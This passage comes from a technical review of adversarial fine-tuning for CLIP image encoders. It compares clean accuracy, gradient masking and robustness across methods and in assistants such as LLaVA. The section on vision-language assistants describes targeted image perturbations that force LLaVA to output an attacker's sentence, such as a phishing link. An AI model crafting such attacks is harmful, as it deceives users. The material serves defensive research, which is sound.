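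Anchoring can prevent some of this loss. PMG-AFT kept slightly more clean accuracy (55.71%) than the model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images without an anchor. Yu and colleagues report a larger advantage for FARE (59.85%), but that result is doubtful because their FARE model gained 20 points on TinyImageNet, even though FARE uses no labels and is trained only to reproduce the original embeddings.

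TeCoA's results also look like forgetting, since the ViT-L/14 encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with it at 2/255 improved on ImageNet while its zero-shot average fell. Robustness may still have lowered ImageNet accuracy, with training on ImageNet labels raising it by more. A fairer baseline than the original CLIP would be the same encoder after ordinary fine-tuning on those labels, which might score higher than TeCoA's 80.2%.

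### What anchoring on ImageNet protects

The results for individual datasets show where FARE's anchor works. The table lists the ViT-L/14 encoder's clean accuracy on each dataset, with datasets ordered by how much clean accuracy FARE lost at 2/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 83.3% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
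| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 99.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 60.7% | 69.1% | 50.3% | 56.5% |
| PCAM (medical) | 52.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 76.1% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 87.9% | 80.1% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
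| FGVC-Aircraft | 31.8% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 11.8% | 22.0% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 50.1% | 70.5% | 37.9% | 63.8% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

At 2/255, FARE preserved most of CLIP's accuracy on everyday objects and pets, and much more than TeCoA did on cars and flowers. On EuroSAT it lost 37.2 points, slightly more than TeCoA. That one dataset accounts for almost half of FARE's average zero-shot loss. On the other 12, FARE lost an average of 3.3 points and TeCoA 11.0. (On PCAM, all the models were close to guessing.)

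An obvious explanation is that anchoring on ImageNet protects only images like those in ImageNet, which has many dogs and cats but hardly any satellite images. Schlarmann and colleagues also measured the remaining drift only on ImageNet, so their results don't show whether it is also small on satellite images.

Part of the drop in accuracy under adversarial fine-tuning is probably forgetting, because accuracy also fell when models were fine-tuned without attacks. On EuroSAT, it fell from 42.59% to 24.39% in tests by Yu and colleagues and from 50.84% to 38.60% in tests by Wang and colleagues.

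More varied images did not solve the problem, though. AdvFLYP, which Xing and colleagues trained on a million web images, scored 23.79% on EuroSAT, compared with 28.74% for their FARE model and 38.32% for the original CLIP. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a random sample of web images may contain few satellite pictures and the basic AdvFLYP loss has no term that keeps the model close to the original.

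Classifying satellite images may also depend more on cues that an attack can change. EuroSAT's images are only 64 pixels wide, and some classes, such as two kinds of cropland, differ mainly in faint texture and colour. If CLIP relies on those details, a robust encoder might have to ignore them. But FARE gained very little robustness on EuroSAT, where its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 6.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

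CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT may be fragile. Four studies that used the same ViT-B/32 encoder reported accuracies between 38.3% and 50.8% for the original model, probably because their class texts and image processing differed. Fine-tuning might shift the image embeddings relative to the class texts without removing the information that separates the classes. Training a linear classifier on the embeddings would test this. If it recovered the lost accuracy, the encoder could still distinguish the classes.

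### Losses that grow with the budget

If robustness itself reduces clean accuracy, more robustness should reduce it further, and with few exceptions it does. The table gives clean accuracies from Khodabandeh and colleagues, who trained the ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet with FARE and LORE.

| Method and training budget | ImageNet | Oxford Pets | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 87.5% | 46.1% |
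| FARE, 1/255 | 56.6% | 86.1% | 27.2% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 52.9% | 82.7% | 18.4% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 42.6% | 71.8% | 15.7% |
| LORE, 1/255 | 57.4% | 86.9% | 29.9% |
| LORE, 2/255 | 55.7% | 84.3% | 23.0% |
| LORE, 4/255 | 50.1% | 79.3% | 17.7% |

With FARE, accuracy on EuroSAT fell 18.9 points at a budget of 1/255, more than three fifths of its loss at 4/255. ImageNet accuracy fell only 3.2 points at 1/255 but 17.2 at 4/255. A large loss at the smallest budget looks like forgetting, while a loss that grows steadily on the anchored images looks like a consequence of robustness. However, EuroSAT accuracy was already approaching the 10% expected from guessing, so it could not fall much further at larger budgets.

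Unfamiliar images cannot explain the loss on ImageNet, but poor training can explain some of it. In the better-trained runs by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE on the same type of encoder had 62.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, almost the same as the original CLIP's 62.2%. At 4/255, accuracy still fell to 51.1%. The larger ViT-L/14 lost only 4.5 points at 4/255, so the loss may depend on the size of the encoder.

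Longer training does not seem to eliminate the loss either. Singh and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers still lost several points of clean accuracy after at least 50 epochs. Forgetting is an unlikely cause when a model keeps training on the same images and labels.

A larger budget does not always reduce clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe PMG-AFT's clean accuracy as almost unaffected when they raised the budget from 1/255 to 4/255. LORE's clean accuracy with a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 also held steady when Khodabandeh and colleagues doubled the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255, but its accuracy under attacks of only 1/255 fell from 73.5% to 65.0%. LORE limits drift on clean images, so it may preserve accuracy on them while accuracy on slightly perturbed images drops.

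None of the main anchored methods has matched the original CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems that robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy, because the averages include datasets unlike the fine-tuning images, where forgetting could also lower accuracy. Trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the FARE model of Xing and colleagues averaged 59.45%, compared with CLIP's 62.03%. But on five of the 14 datasets, including pets, scenes and textures, its clean accuracy was within a quarter of a point of CLIP's. On pets, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 36.39% with no loss of clean accuracy. At small budgets, a model can therefore gain some robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

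Each explanation probably holds under different conditions. Forgetting seems to cause much of the accuracy loss on unfamiliar images, even with small perturbations. At 4/255, current encoders also lose accuracy on the images used for anchoring, which is more consistent with a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

### An experiment to separate the two

To separate the explanations, researchers could vary the anchoring images and the perturbation budget independently. One suitable design would train FARE at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 with three sets of images, giving each run the same number of updates on ImageNet:

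1. ImageNet alone, as before.
2. ImageNet plus clean satellite images, with a penalty if their embeddings drift from the original ones.
3. ImageNet plus satellite images that PGD perturbs during training, using FARE's loss for both.

The satellite images should come from a collection other than EuroSAT, so that EuroSAT remains a test on a new dataset. Medical images or another unfamiliar type could serve as a control, since accuracy on them should not improve if the benefit comes from covering satellite images.

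If forgetting explains the whole loss, both additions should bring clean accuracy on EuroSAT close to the original model's at every budget, and the third set should also make the encoder robust on satellite images. If robustness itself lowers clean accuracy, the second set might restore clean accuracy without making the encoder robust on satellite images. With the third set, clean accuracy would fall again as the budget increased.

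Repeating the third run with ten times as many satellite images would test whether the remaining loss of clean accuracy comes from limited data, as in the example by Prach and Lampert. If it does, the loss should shrink at a fixed budget. The researchers would need to compare whole trade-off curves, because an encoder can also regain clean accuracy by becoming less robust.

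## Whether the retained accuracy comes with real robustness

A model can keep its clean accuracy by giving up robustness. The original CLIP is the extreme case, since it has lost no clean accuracy but almost any attack defeats it. Training on weak perturbations, or tying the encoder too tightly to the original, produces a model somewhere between CLIP and a robust one. A good test of robust accuracy reveals the missing robustness, but a poor test can hide it, because a model may resist the attack that the researchers chose and fail against a better one.

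### Gradient masking

If training makes the gradient of the loss uninformative, PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose an attacker can shift an image by up to 4 units in either direction along a line, and the model misclassifies it only for shifts between +2.3 and +2.8. At the original image, the loss rises slightly towards negative shifts, so PGD with a step of 1 moves to −4 and stays there, and the test counts the image as robust. Steps of 1 in the other direction would also miss the error, because they land on +2 and +3. An attack that shortens its steps or tries many random points could find it. A real 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values to change instead of one, so nobody can check every possibility.

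AutoAttack is less likely than PGD to overstate robustness, because it adapts its step size, includes a loss that doesn't flatten when predictions are overconfident, and has one attack that needs no gradients. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. A much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD is therefore a warning sign that the robustness may not be real. Some drop is normal. In tests by Yu and colleagues, TeCoA's accuracy was 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, and PMG-AFT's was 1.7 points lower.

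### TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack

TGA-ZSR, which preserves CLIP's attention maps, has the largest known gap in this literature between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues retrained it on ImageNet and tested it on 14 other datasets at 1/255. Its accuracy averaged 37.93% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. On Oxford Pets, its 73.34% under PGD was the highest of any method, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.06%. The original CLIP averaged 0.05% under AutoAttack and had almost nine points more clean accuracy, so a user would have been better off without the fine-tuning.

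Overconfidence alone does not explain the result. Xing and colleagues also ran CW, an attack that tries to shrink the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The gradient of that gap does not vanish when the model is very confident, yet TGA-ZSR still reached 38.24% accuracy under the attack.

They suggest that TGA-ZSR overfitted to the attack strength used in training, because its accuracy under PGD fell to 9.31% at 2/255, about half of TeCoA's 17.89%. But that would not explain its AutoAttack result at 1/255, the same strength used in training. The model may instead have overfitted to the kind of perturbations PGD produces. Training used two steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255, which, starting from the clean image, can only leave a pixel value unchanged or shift it by exactly 1/255. AutoAttack also tries the values in between. TeCoA and PMG-AFT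 trained against the same kind of attack without collapsing, so TGA-ZSR's attention terms would also have to contribute. A mistake in the AutoAttack run is also possible.

Yu and colleagues had reported much better results for their own method: 42.09% under PGD-100, 40.50% under CW and 30.86% under AutoAttack. However, the AutoAttack figure comes from a different model. They lowered β, the weight that holds the clean attention maps in place, from 0.05 to 0.009 for that test but kept it at 0.05 for CW. The clean accuracy of 56.44% belongs to the model with β = 0.05, so it should not be paired with the 30.86%. They do not explain the change, but it suggests that their main model did worse under AutoAttack. They concede that the improvement under this attack is limited.

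Independent results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced CARE, found TGA-ZSR about as robust under AutoAttack as TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, so the method doesn't always mask gradients. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports 37.66% for TGA-ZSR and 38.43% for TeCoA at 1/255, and 29.32% for TGA-ZSR and 26.33% for TeCoA at 2/255. These figures help show whether TGA-ZSR's robustness is real only if the attack used to measure them can get around masked gradients.

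The length of training may matter. Yu and colleagues trained for three to four hours at 885 seconds per pass over TinyImageNet, or about 12 to 16 passes and at most 13,000 updates. Xing and colleagues made at least ten passes over ImageNet, or more than 46,000 updates. After each pass, Xing and colleagues checked robustness on TinyImageNet, and they stopped when ten passes had brought no improvement. If that check used PGD, a model learning to mask its gradients would have seemed to become more robust, and training would have continued.

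TGA-ZSR's high scores under PGD are therefore weak evidence of robustness. A convincing result would give AutoAttack and clean accuracy for the same weights.

### The 2026 rerun

The table gives the averages that Xing and colleagues measured across the 14 datasets. All the models use CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and a training and test budget of 1/255. They were fine-tuned on ImageNet, except for AdvFLYP, which used a million captioned web images.

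| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, both added terms | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

TGA-ZSR would have ranked second if the models had been tested only with PGD. The other fine-tuned models lost only one or two points under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 was an adequate test for them, but establishing that required running the stronger attack.

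The paper also averages accuracy over PGD, CW and AutoAttack, which puts TGA-ZSR (25.41%) above FARE (22.08%). This average is misleading because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so each method's lowest accuracy across the three attacks is more informative.

FARE kept the most clean accuracy in this study, scoring 8.1 points higher than TeCoA on clean images, but it scored 11.2 points lower under AutoAttack. Only 35% of its correct answers stayed correct under the attack, compared with 63% of TeCoA's. AdvFLYP with both added terms beat TeCoA and PMG-AFT on clean images and under AutoAttack, so weaker robustness cannot explain its higher clean accuracy.

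### Why FARE did better in other studies

Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, found it about as robust as TeCoA on the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. Encoder size cannot be the main reason for the difference, because they also found near parity on ViT-B/32, as did Dong and colleagues in a second 2026 rerun. The next table compares the three studies on ViT-B/32, with models trained on ImageNet and tested at the perturbation budget used in training, 1/255.

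| Study | FARE, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, robust | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5% | 53.1% | 38.0% | 38.2% |
| Dong and colleagues | 59.67% | 52.62% | 37.18% | 37.62% |
| Xing and colleagues | 59.45% | 51.35% | 20.97% | 32.17% |

The datasets differ somewhat, and Schlarmann and colleagues used only the first two attacks of AutoAttack. These differences affect both methods, so they are unlikely to explain a gap that appears in only one study. The clean accuracies agree closely, but FARE's robust accuracy stands out.

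The stopping rule is unlikely to explain the weaker FARE model, which Xing and colleagues trained for at least ten passes, compared with two for Schlarmann and colleagues' model. The learning rate does not explain it well either. The 2026 rerun used a rate ten times as high, and when Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE, a higher rate raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. However, the effect of a given rate depends on the optimiser. Schlarmann and colleagues used AdamW, which typically makes much larger updates than plain gradient descent at the same rate, and Xing and colleagues do not name their optimiser.

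The number of steps in the training attack is a more plausible cause. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps, and Xing and colleagues used two. A short training attack doesn't seem to hurt TeCoA. Its original version, trained with two steps and ten passes, had 38.2% zero-shot robust accuracy at 1/255, the same as the later version trained with ten steps and two passes.

FARE may need more steps because its loss has no gradient at the clean image when training begins. Even from a random starting point, the gradient is a poor guide for the first step, so a two-step attack has only one useful step. The encoder would then train against perturbations much weaker than the budget allows. Consistent with this, the FARE model in the 2026 rerun withstood attacks of 1/255 about as well as Schlarmann and colleagues' model withstood attacks of 2/255 (20.97% and 20.1%).

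Yu and colleagues also trained with two steps and found that FARE had lower accuracy under AutoAttack (19.78%) than TeCoA (26.55%). However, they trained on TinyImageNet, and their FARE results look unreliable because accuracy was lower under PGD-100 (18.25%) than under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues' results count against the explanation. They trained with a three-step attack, and if they used it for FARE too, one extra step would have had to close almost the whole gap. Retraining FARE with two, three and ten steps and no other changes would settle whether the explanation holds.

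### When trade-off curves cross

Even a sound test can rank two methods wrongly if it uses only one setting of each. Most methods have a setting that exchanges clean accuracy for robustness, such as the training budget or the weight of a loss term. Suppose two invented methods, A and B, give these results at three settings:

| Setting | A, clean | A, robust | B, clean | B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
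| Light | 60% | 20% | 57% | 18% |
| Medium | 55% | 30% | 53% | 33% |
| Strong | 45% | 36% | 48% | 40% |

A would score better on both measures in a study that used the light setting, and B would in one that used the strong setting. At the medium setting, each method scores better on one measure. The trade-off curves cross, so A is the better choice for a user who needs 57% clean accuracy and B for one who can accept 48%.

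On ViT-L/14, whether FARE is more robust than TeCoA depends on the perturbation size used in training. When both train at 2/255, FARE is less robust to attacks of 4/255. But FARE trained at 4/255 has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA trained at 2/255 and is more robust to those attacks.

### Attacks stronger than those in training

Rankings can also change with the strength of the test attack. Xing and colleagues trained all their models at 1/255 and tested them at larger budgets. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack.

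| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| TeCoA | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| AdvFLYP | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, both added terms | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

Doubling the perturbation budget roughly halved robust accuracy for most methods, and at 4/255 it was almost zero. PMG-AFT was more robust than TeCoA at the two smaller budgets but slightly less robust at 4/255. AdvFLYP's added terms also stopped helping at the largest budget.

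Dong and colleagues measured a slower decline with a weaker attack, 20-step PGD. TeCoA's robust accuracy fell from 38.91% at 1/255 to 25.43% at 2/255 and 8.38% at 4/255, while FARE's fell from 37.93% to 24.87% and 7.74%. PMG-AFT scored higher than both at 1/255 (39.72%) but lower than both at 2/255 (23.38%).

Training at a larger budget improves accuracy under strong attacks but greatly reduces clean accuracy. When Dong and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255 instead of 1/255, its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 7.74% to 16.57%, while its clean accuracy fell from 59.67% to 37.95%. A model trained at 1/255 may therefore perform very well on clean images and against attacks at 1/255, but still have very little robustness at 4/255.

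### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues proposed a single score that covers a range of budgets. Let A(ε) be a model's accuracy under attacks of size ε, so that A(0) is its clean accuracy, and let ε\* be the target budget. Expected robustness is the average accuracy from zero to the target:

E = (1/ε\*) ∫₀^ε\* A(ε) dε

In practice, researchers measure accuracy at a few budgets, join the points with straight lines and compute the area under them. With a target of 4/255 and measurements at every whole step of 1/255, the estimate is

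E ≈ ¼ · [ ½A(0) + A(1/255) + A(2/255) + A(3/255) + ½A(4/255) ].

Two invented models give these accuracies:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| B | 62% | 57% | 52% | 46% | 40% |

Model A scores ¼ · (40 + 70 + 52 + 34 + 10) = 51.5%, and model B scores ¼ · (31 + 57 + 52 + 46 + 20) = 51.5%. The scores are equal, although A is 18 points more accurate on clean images and B is twice as accurate as A at the target budget.

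Expected robustness can also rise while accuracy under attack at the target budget falls. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ConvNeXt on Stanford Dogs with a target budget of 4/255, Epsilon-Scheduling raised expected robustness from 50.61% to 53.19% and clean accuracy from 68.90% to 78.39%, but it lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 31.61% to 26.31%. With a robust ConvNeXt on Stanford Cars, clean accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but expected robustness fell from 78.69% to 77.99%.

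Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the score reflects a realistic situation in which some images are perturbed more than others and some not at all. But an attacker who can use 4/255 has little reason to use less, so for many systems a mixture of clean images and full-strength attacks would be more realistic. If one image in ten is attacked at 4/255, model A is right 74.0% of the time and model B 59.8%. If half the images are attacked, A is right 50% of the time and B 51%. Their definition of the score allows for such mixtures, since users can replace the uniform average with other weights.

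Expected robustness can also be overestimated if the attack used to measure it is weak. Ngnawé and colleagues use ten steps of one gradient-based attack for their main results, so a model that masks its gradients could score well at every perturbation budget without being robust.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of two fine-tuning methods should use the same conditions for both:

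- The original encoder, the class texts and the test datasets.
- The fine-tuning images and the number of updates, unless the choice of data is part of the method.
- The budget, number of steps, step size and starting point of the training attack, with enough steps for each method's loss.
- The rule for ending training and choosing the final weights, based on an attack that masked gradients cannot easily fool.
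- The test attack, its budgets and the image resolution. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR images at their original 32 × 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 values to change instead of the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 version.
- The weights behind each pair of clean and robust accuracies.
- The effort spent on tuning, with several settings of each method, so that readers can compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

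## What happens in vision-language assistants that reuse the encoder

The tests so far mostly measure the encoder as a classifier. In a vision-language assistant, the encoder's output goes to a language model instead, which describes the image or answers questions about it. Two openly available assistants, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, both use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder:

1. The encoder cuts the image into patches and outputs a vector for each one.
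2. A connector passes these vectors to the language model. In LLaVA, a small network converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words. In OpenFlamingo, added attention layers let the language model draw on the vectors as it writes.
3. The language model writes its answer from the image vectors and the user's text.

The assistant's developers kept the encoder frozen while they trained the other parts, so those parts learned to use that specific encoder's output. If fine-tuning changes the output, the assistant can fail even though its language model hasn't changed. Even a change in the length of the output vectors can cause this, although it doesn't affect zero-shot classification.

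FARE's loss compares only the class token, but LLaVA uses patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so it was unclear whether a FARE encoder would work in LLaVA.

### Swapping the encoder without retraining

Schlarmann and colleagues put their TeCoA and FARE encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B without training any other part of the models. They tested captioning on COCO and Flickr30k, general visual questions on VQAv2, and questions about text in images on TextVQA. They attacked 500 images per dataset, starting with 100 steps of APGD aimed at several human-written captions or answers in turn. They then continued at higher numerical precision on the images on which those attacks had failed. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

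| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
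| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

FARE kept more clean performance than TeCoA in both assistants and was usually more robust. LLaVA's larger 13B version gave similar results on clean images.

These averages combine accuracy on VQAv2 and TextVQA with CIDEr scores on the caption datasets, so they are not percentages. CIDEr compares a caption with ones that people wrote for the same image and can exceed 100. LLaVA with the original CLIP scores 115.5 on COCO and 37.1 on TextVQA, so captions dominate the average. Against attacks of 4/255, FARE trained at that budget averaged 31.9 on captions, compared with 27.4 for TeCoA, but their accuracy on questions was almost the same (20.7% and 20.5%).

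The loss on clean images also varies by benchmark, which the average doesn't show. When LLaVA used a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, its scores were lower than with the original encoder by 4% on VQAv2, 5% on COCO, 8% on Flickr30k and 14% on TextVQA.

### Targeted attacks, missing objects and science questions

An attacker may want the assistant to produce a particular sentence, such as a link to a phishing site or advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. With the original CLIP, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence every time, even at 2/255. With the fine-tuned encoders, it never did at that budget. At 4/255, attacks on the encoders trained at 2/255 succeeded in 3.3% of cases with TeCoA and 2.0% with FARE, while attacks on those trained at 4/255 never succeeded. Reducing the attack to 500 steps lowered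 its success rate against the original CLIP at 2/255 to 59.3%.

An assistant can avoid outputting the attacker's chosen sentence and still fail to give a useful answer. In *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), no targeted attack at 4/255 succeeded against LLaVA with a TeCoA or FARE encoder, but its captions under attack scored only 65.2 and 80.4, respectively. At 16/255, a much more visible perturbation, the attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against TeCoA and 65.0% against FARE.

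Attacks can also carry over between assistants. Images perturbed to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP reduced LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5, although the two assistants use different language models. When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, it scored 115.9 on the same images.

The POPE benchmark uses yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a knife in the image?", to test whether an assistant reports objects that are not in the picture. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the assistant finds. LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP. At a training strength of 2/255, it scored 75.9 with TeCoA and 80.8 with FARE, and at 4/255 it scored 72.2 with TeCoA and 76.3 with FARE. F1 falls when the assistant overlooks an object as well as when it reports an absent one, though Schlarmann and colleagues describe the drop as hallucination.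 In one of their examples, LLaVA with TeCoA answers "no" when asked whether a picture full of people contains a person.

On science questions with images, accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.4% with FARE and to 61.1% with TeCoA, again at 2/255. The paper concludes that FARE does not harm reasoning. However, each question comes with a written explanation of the concept, so a language model may answer many of them without relying much on the image.

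Both methods also made LLaVA less likely to comply with harmful requests accompanied by adversarial images, but Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

### Other ways to fine-tune the encoder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, repeated the swap with encoders trained on COCO at 4/255. On clean images, average caption scores were 102.4 with CLIP, 64.7 with TeCoA, 66.1 with PMG-AFT and 82.7 with FARE. PMG-AFT's frozen teacher helped very little here. COCO may suit PMG-AFT and TeCoA poorly because its images often show several objects, while both losses require one class per image.

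Their own method, DAFT, adds captions to FARE's loss. With t⁺ for the image's caption and t⁻ for the most similar wrong caption in the batch, it minimises

max( cos(φ(x′), ψ(t⁻)) − cos(φ(x′), ψ(t⁺)) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖².

The first term is zero once the right caption leads by at least 0.2. Under attacks of 4/255, DAFT had a higher average caption score than FARE (32.7 vs. 30.6) and higher accuracy on questions (24.5% vs. 23.6%). On clean images, its caption score was lower (80.8 vs. 82.7), as was its accuracy on questions (47.5% vs. 48.1%). This looks more like a different trade-off between robustness and clean performance than a clear improvement.

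*AdPO* (2025) treats adversarial training as preference optimisation, a technique for teaching language models to favour some answers over others, and trains on both clean and perturbed images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) later found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that AdPO improved on FARE on clean and attacked images but remained weak against strong attacks.

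*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies the same swap to models that control robots. Like FARE, it matches the original embeddings on attacked images, but it adds a separate loss term for clean images.

### Training the assistant on a robust encoder

All these methods limit how far the encoder can change, because the rest of the assistant has to work with its output. Some researchers think this also limits robustness, so they instead start from an encoder with large-scale robust pretraining and train the connector and language model on its output.

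*Double Visual Defense* trained the encoder ΔCLIP on perturbed web images from the start, using CLIP's contrastive loss plus a captioning loss. Training used about 5.8 billion image samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE's two passes over ImageNet, and took a week on a large cluster. ΔLLaVA is LLaVA trained in the usual way on this encoder. Δ²LLaVA also perturbs the images while the assistant learns to follow instructions, so that the language model learns to predict the right words under attack. The FARE encoder in the table and this version of Δ²LLaVA were both trained at 4/255.

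| Assistant | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8% | 64.9% |

ΔLLaVA almost matched the original on clean captions and was about twice as robust as LLaVA with FARE. But ΔCLIP is a larger ViT-H encoder and reads images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, so robust pretraining is not the only difference.

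ΔCLIP matched ordinary CLIP on many classification datasets, but reached only 37.8% on EuroSAT's satellite images, compared with 62.6% for CLIP. ΔCLIP had no ordinary image pretraining to forget, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Its training data also differed from CLIP's, but the result suggests that robustness itself may make satellite images harder to classify.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) had less success on clean images. They trained LLaVA on two large encoders that other researchers had pretrained adversarially on web data and then fine-tuned adversarially on ImageNet. With the larger encoder, ViT-G, LLaVA averaged 43.3 across COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA under attacks of 4/255, compared with 21.1 with FARE. On clean images, it averaged 66.6, compared with 72.9 with FARE.

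For a fairer comparison, Malik, Naseer and Khan then trained LLaVA on AdvXL-CLIP-L, a web-pretrained robust encoder of the same size as FARE's, and retrained FARE at 336 × 336 pixels to match. The attack in the table has a budget of 8/255, twice the budget used to train FARE.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
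| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust ViT-B, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L, assistant also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXL-CLIP-L was better than FARE on every measure, so encoder size and resolution cannot explain the whole advantage. However, the encoders were not the only difference, because LLaVA had adapted to the AdvXL encoder but not to FARE. Training the connector and language model with a FARE encoder would show how much of the gap comes from that adaptation. Adaptation alone is not enough, as the ImageNet-only encoder's poor result shows, although that encoder is also smaller.

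The same study helps explain *Robust-LLaVA*'s lower clean scores. LLaVA scored 122.7 on COCO and 42.3% on TextVQA with a ViT-H encoder that had only web pretraining, but 106.3 and 21.0% with the version that had further adversarial training on ImageNet. It was also less robust with the second encoder. Narrow adversarial fine-tuning can evidently damage a model that is already robust.

Adversarially training the assistant failed when the encoder was the original CLIP. Malik and colleagues found that the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the assistant gained no robustness against the strongest attack. *Double Visual Defense* reports a similar collapse. Both results resemble the failures Ngnawé and colleagues saw when fine-tuning ordinary classifiers with full-strength attacks, so raising the attack strength gradually might help here too.

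*Robust-LLaVA* tested whether adding a robust encoder, ViT-G, beside the original CLIP would preserve clean performance. The pair restored CLIP's clean average of 85.5, but under attacks of 4/255 it averaged 12.7, compared with 53.6 for ViT-G alone, because the attacker needed to fool only the weaker encoder.

### Image quality and text in images

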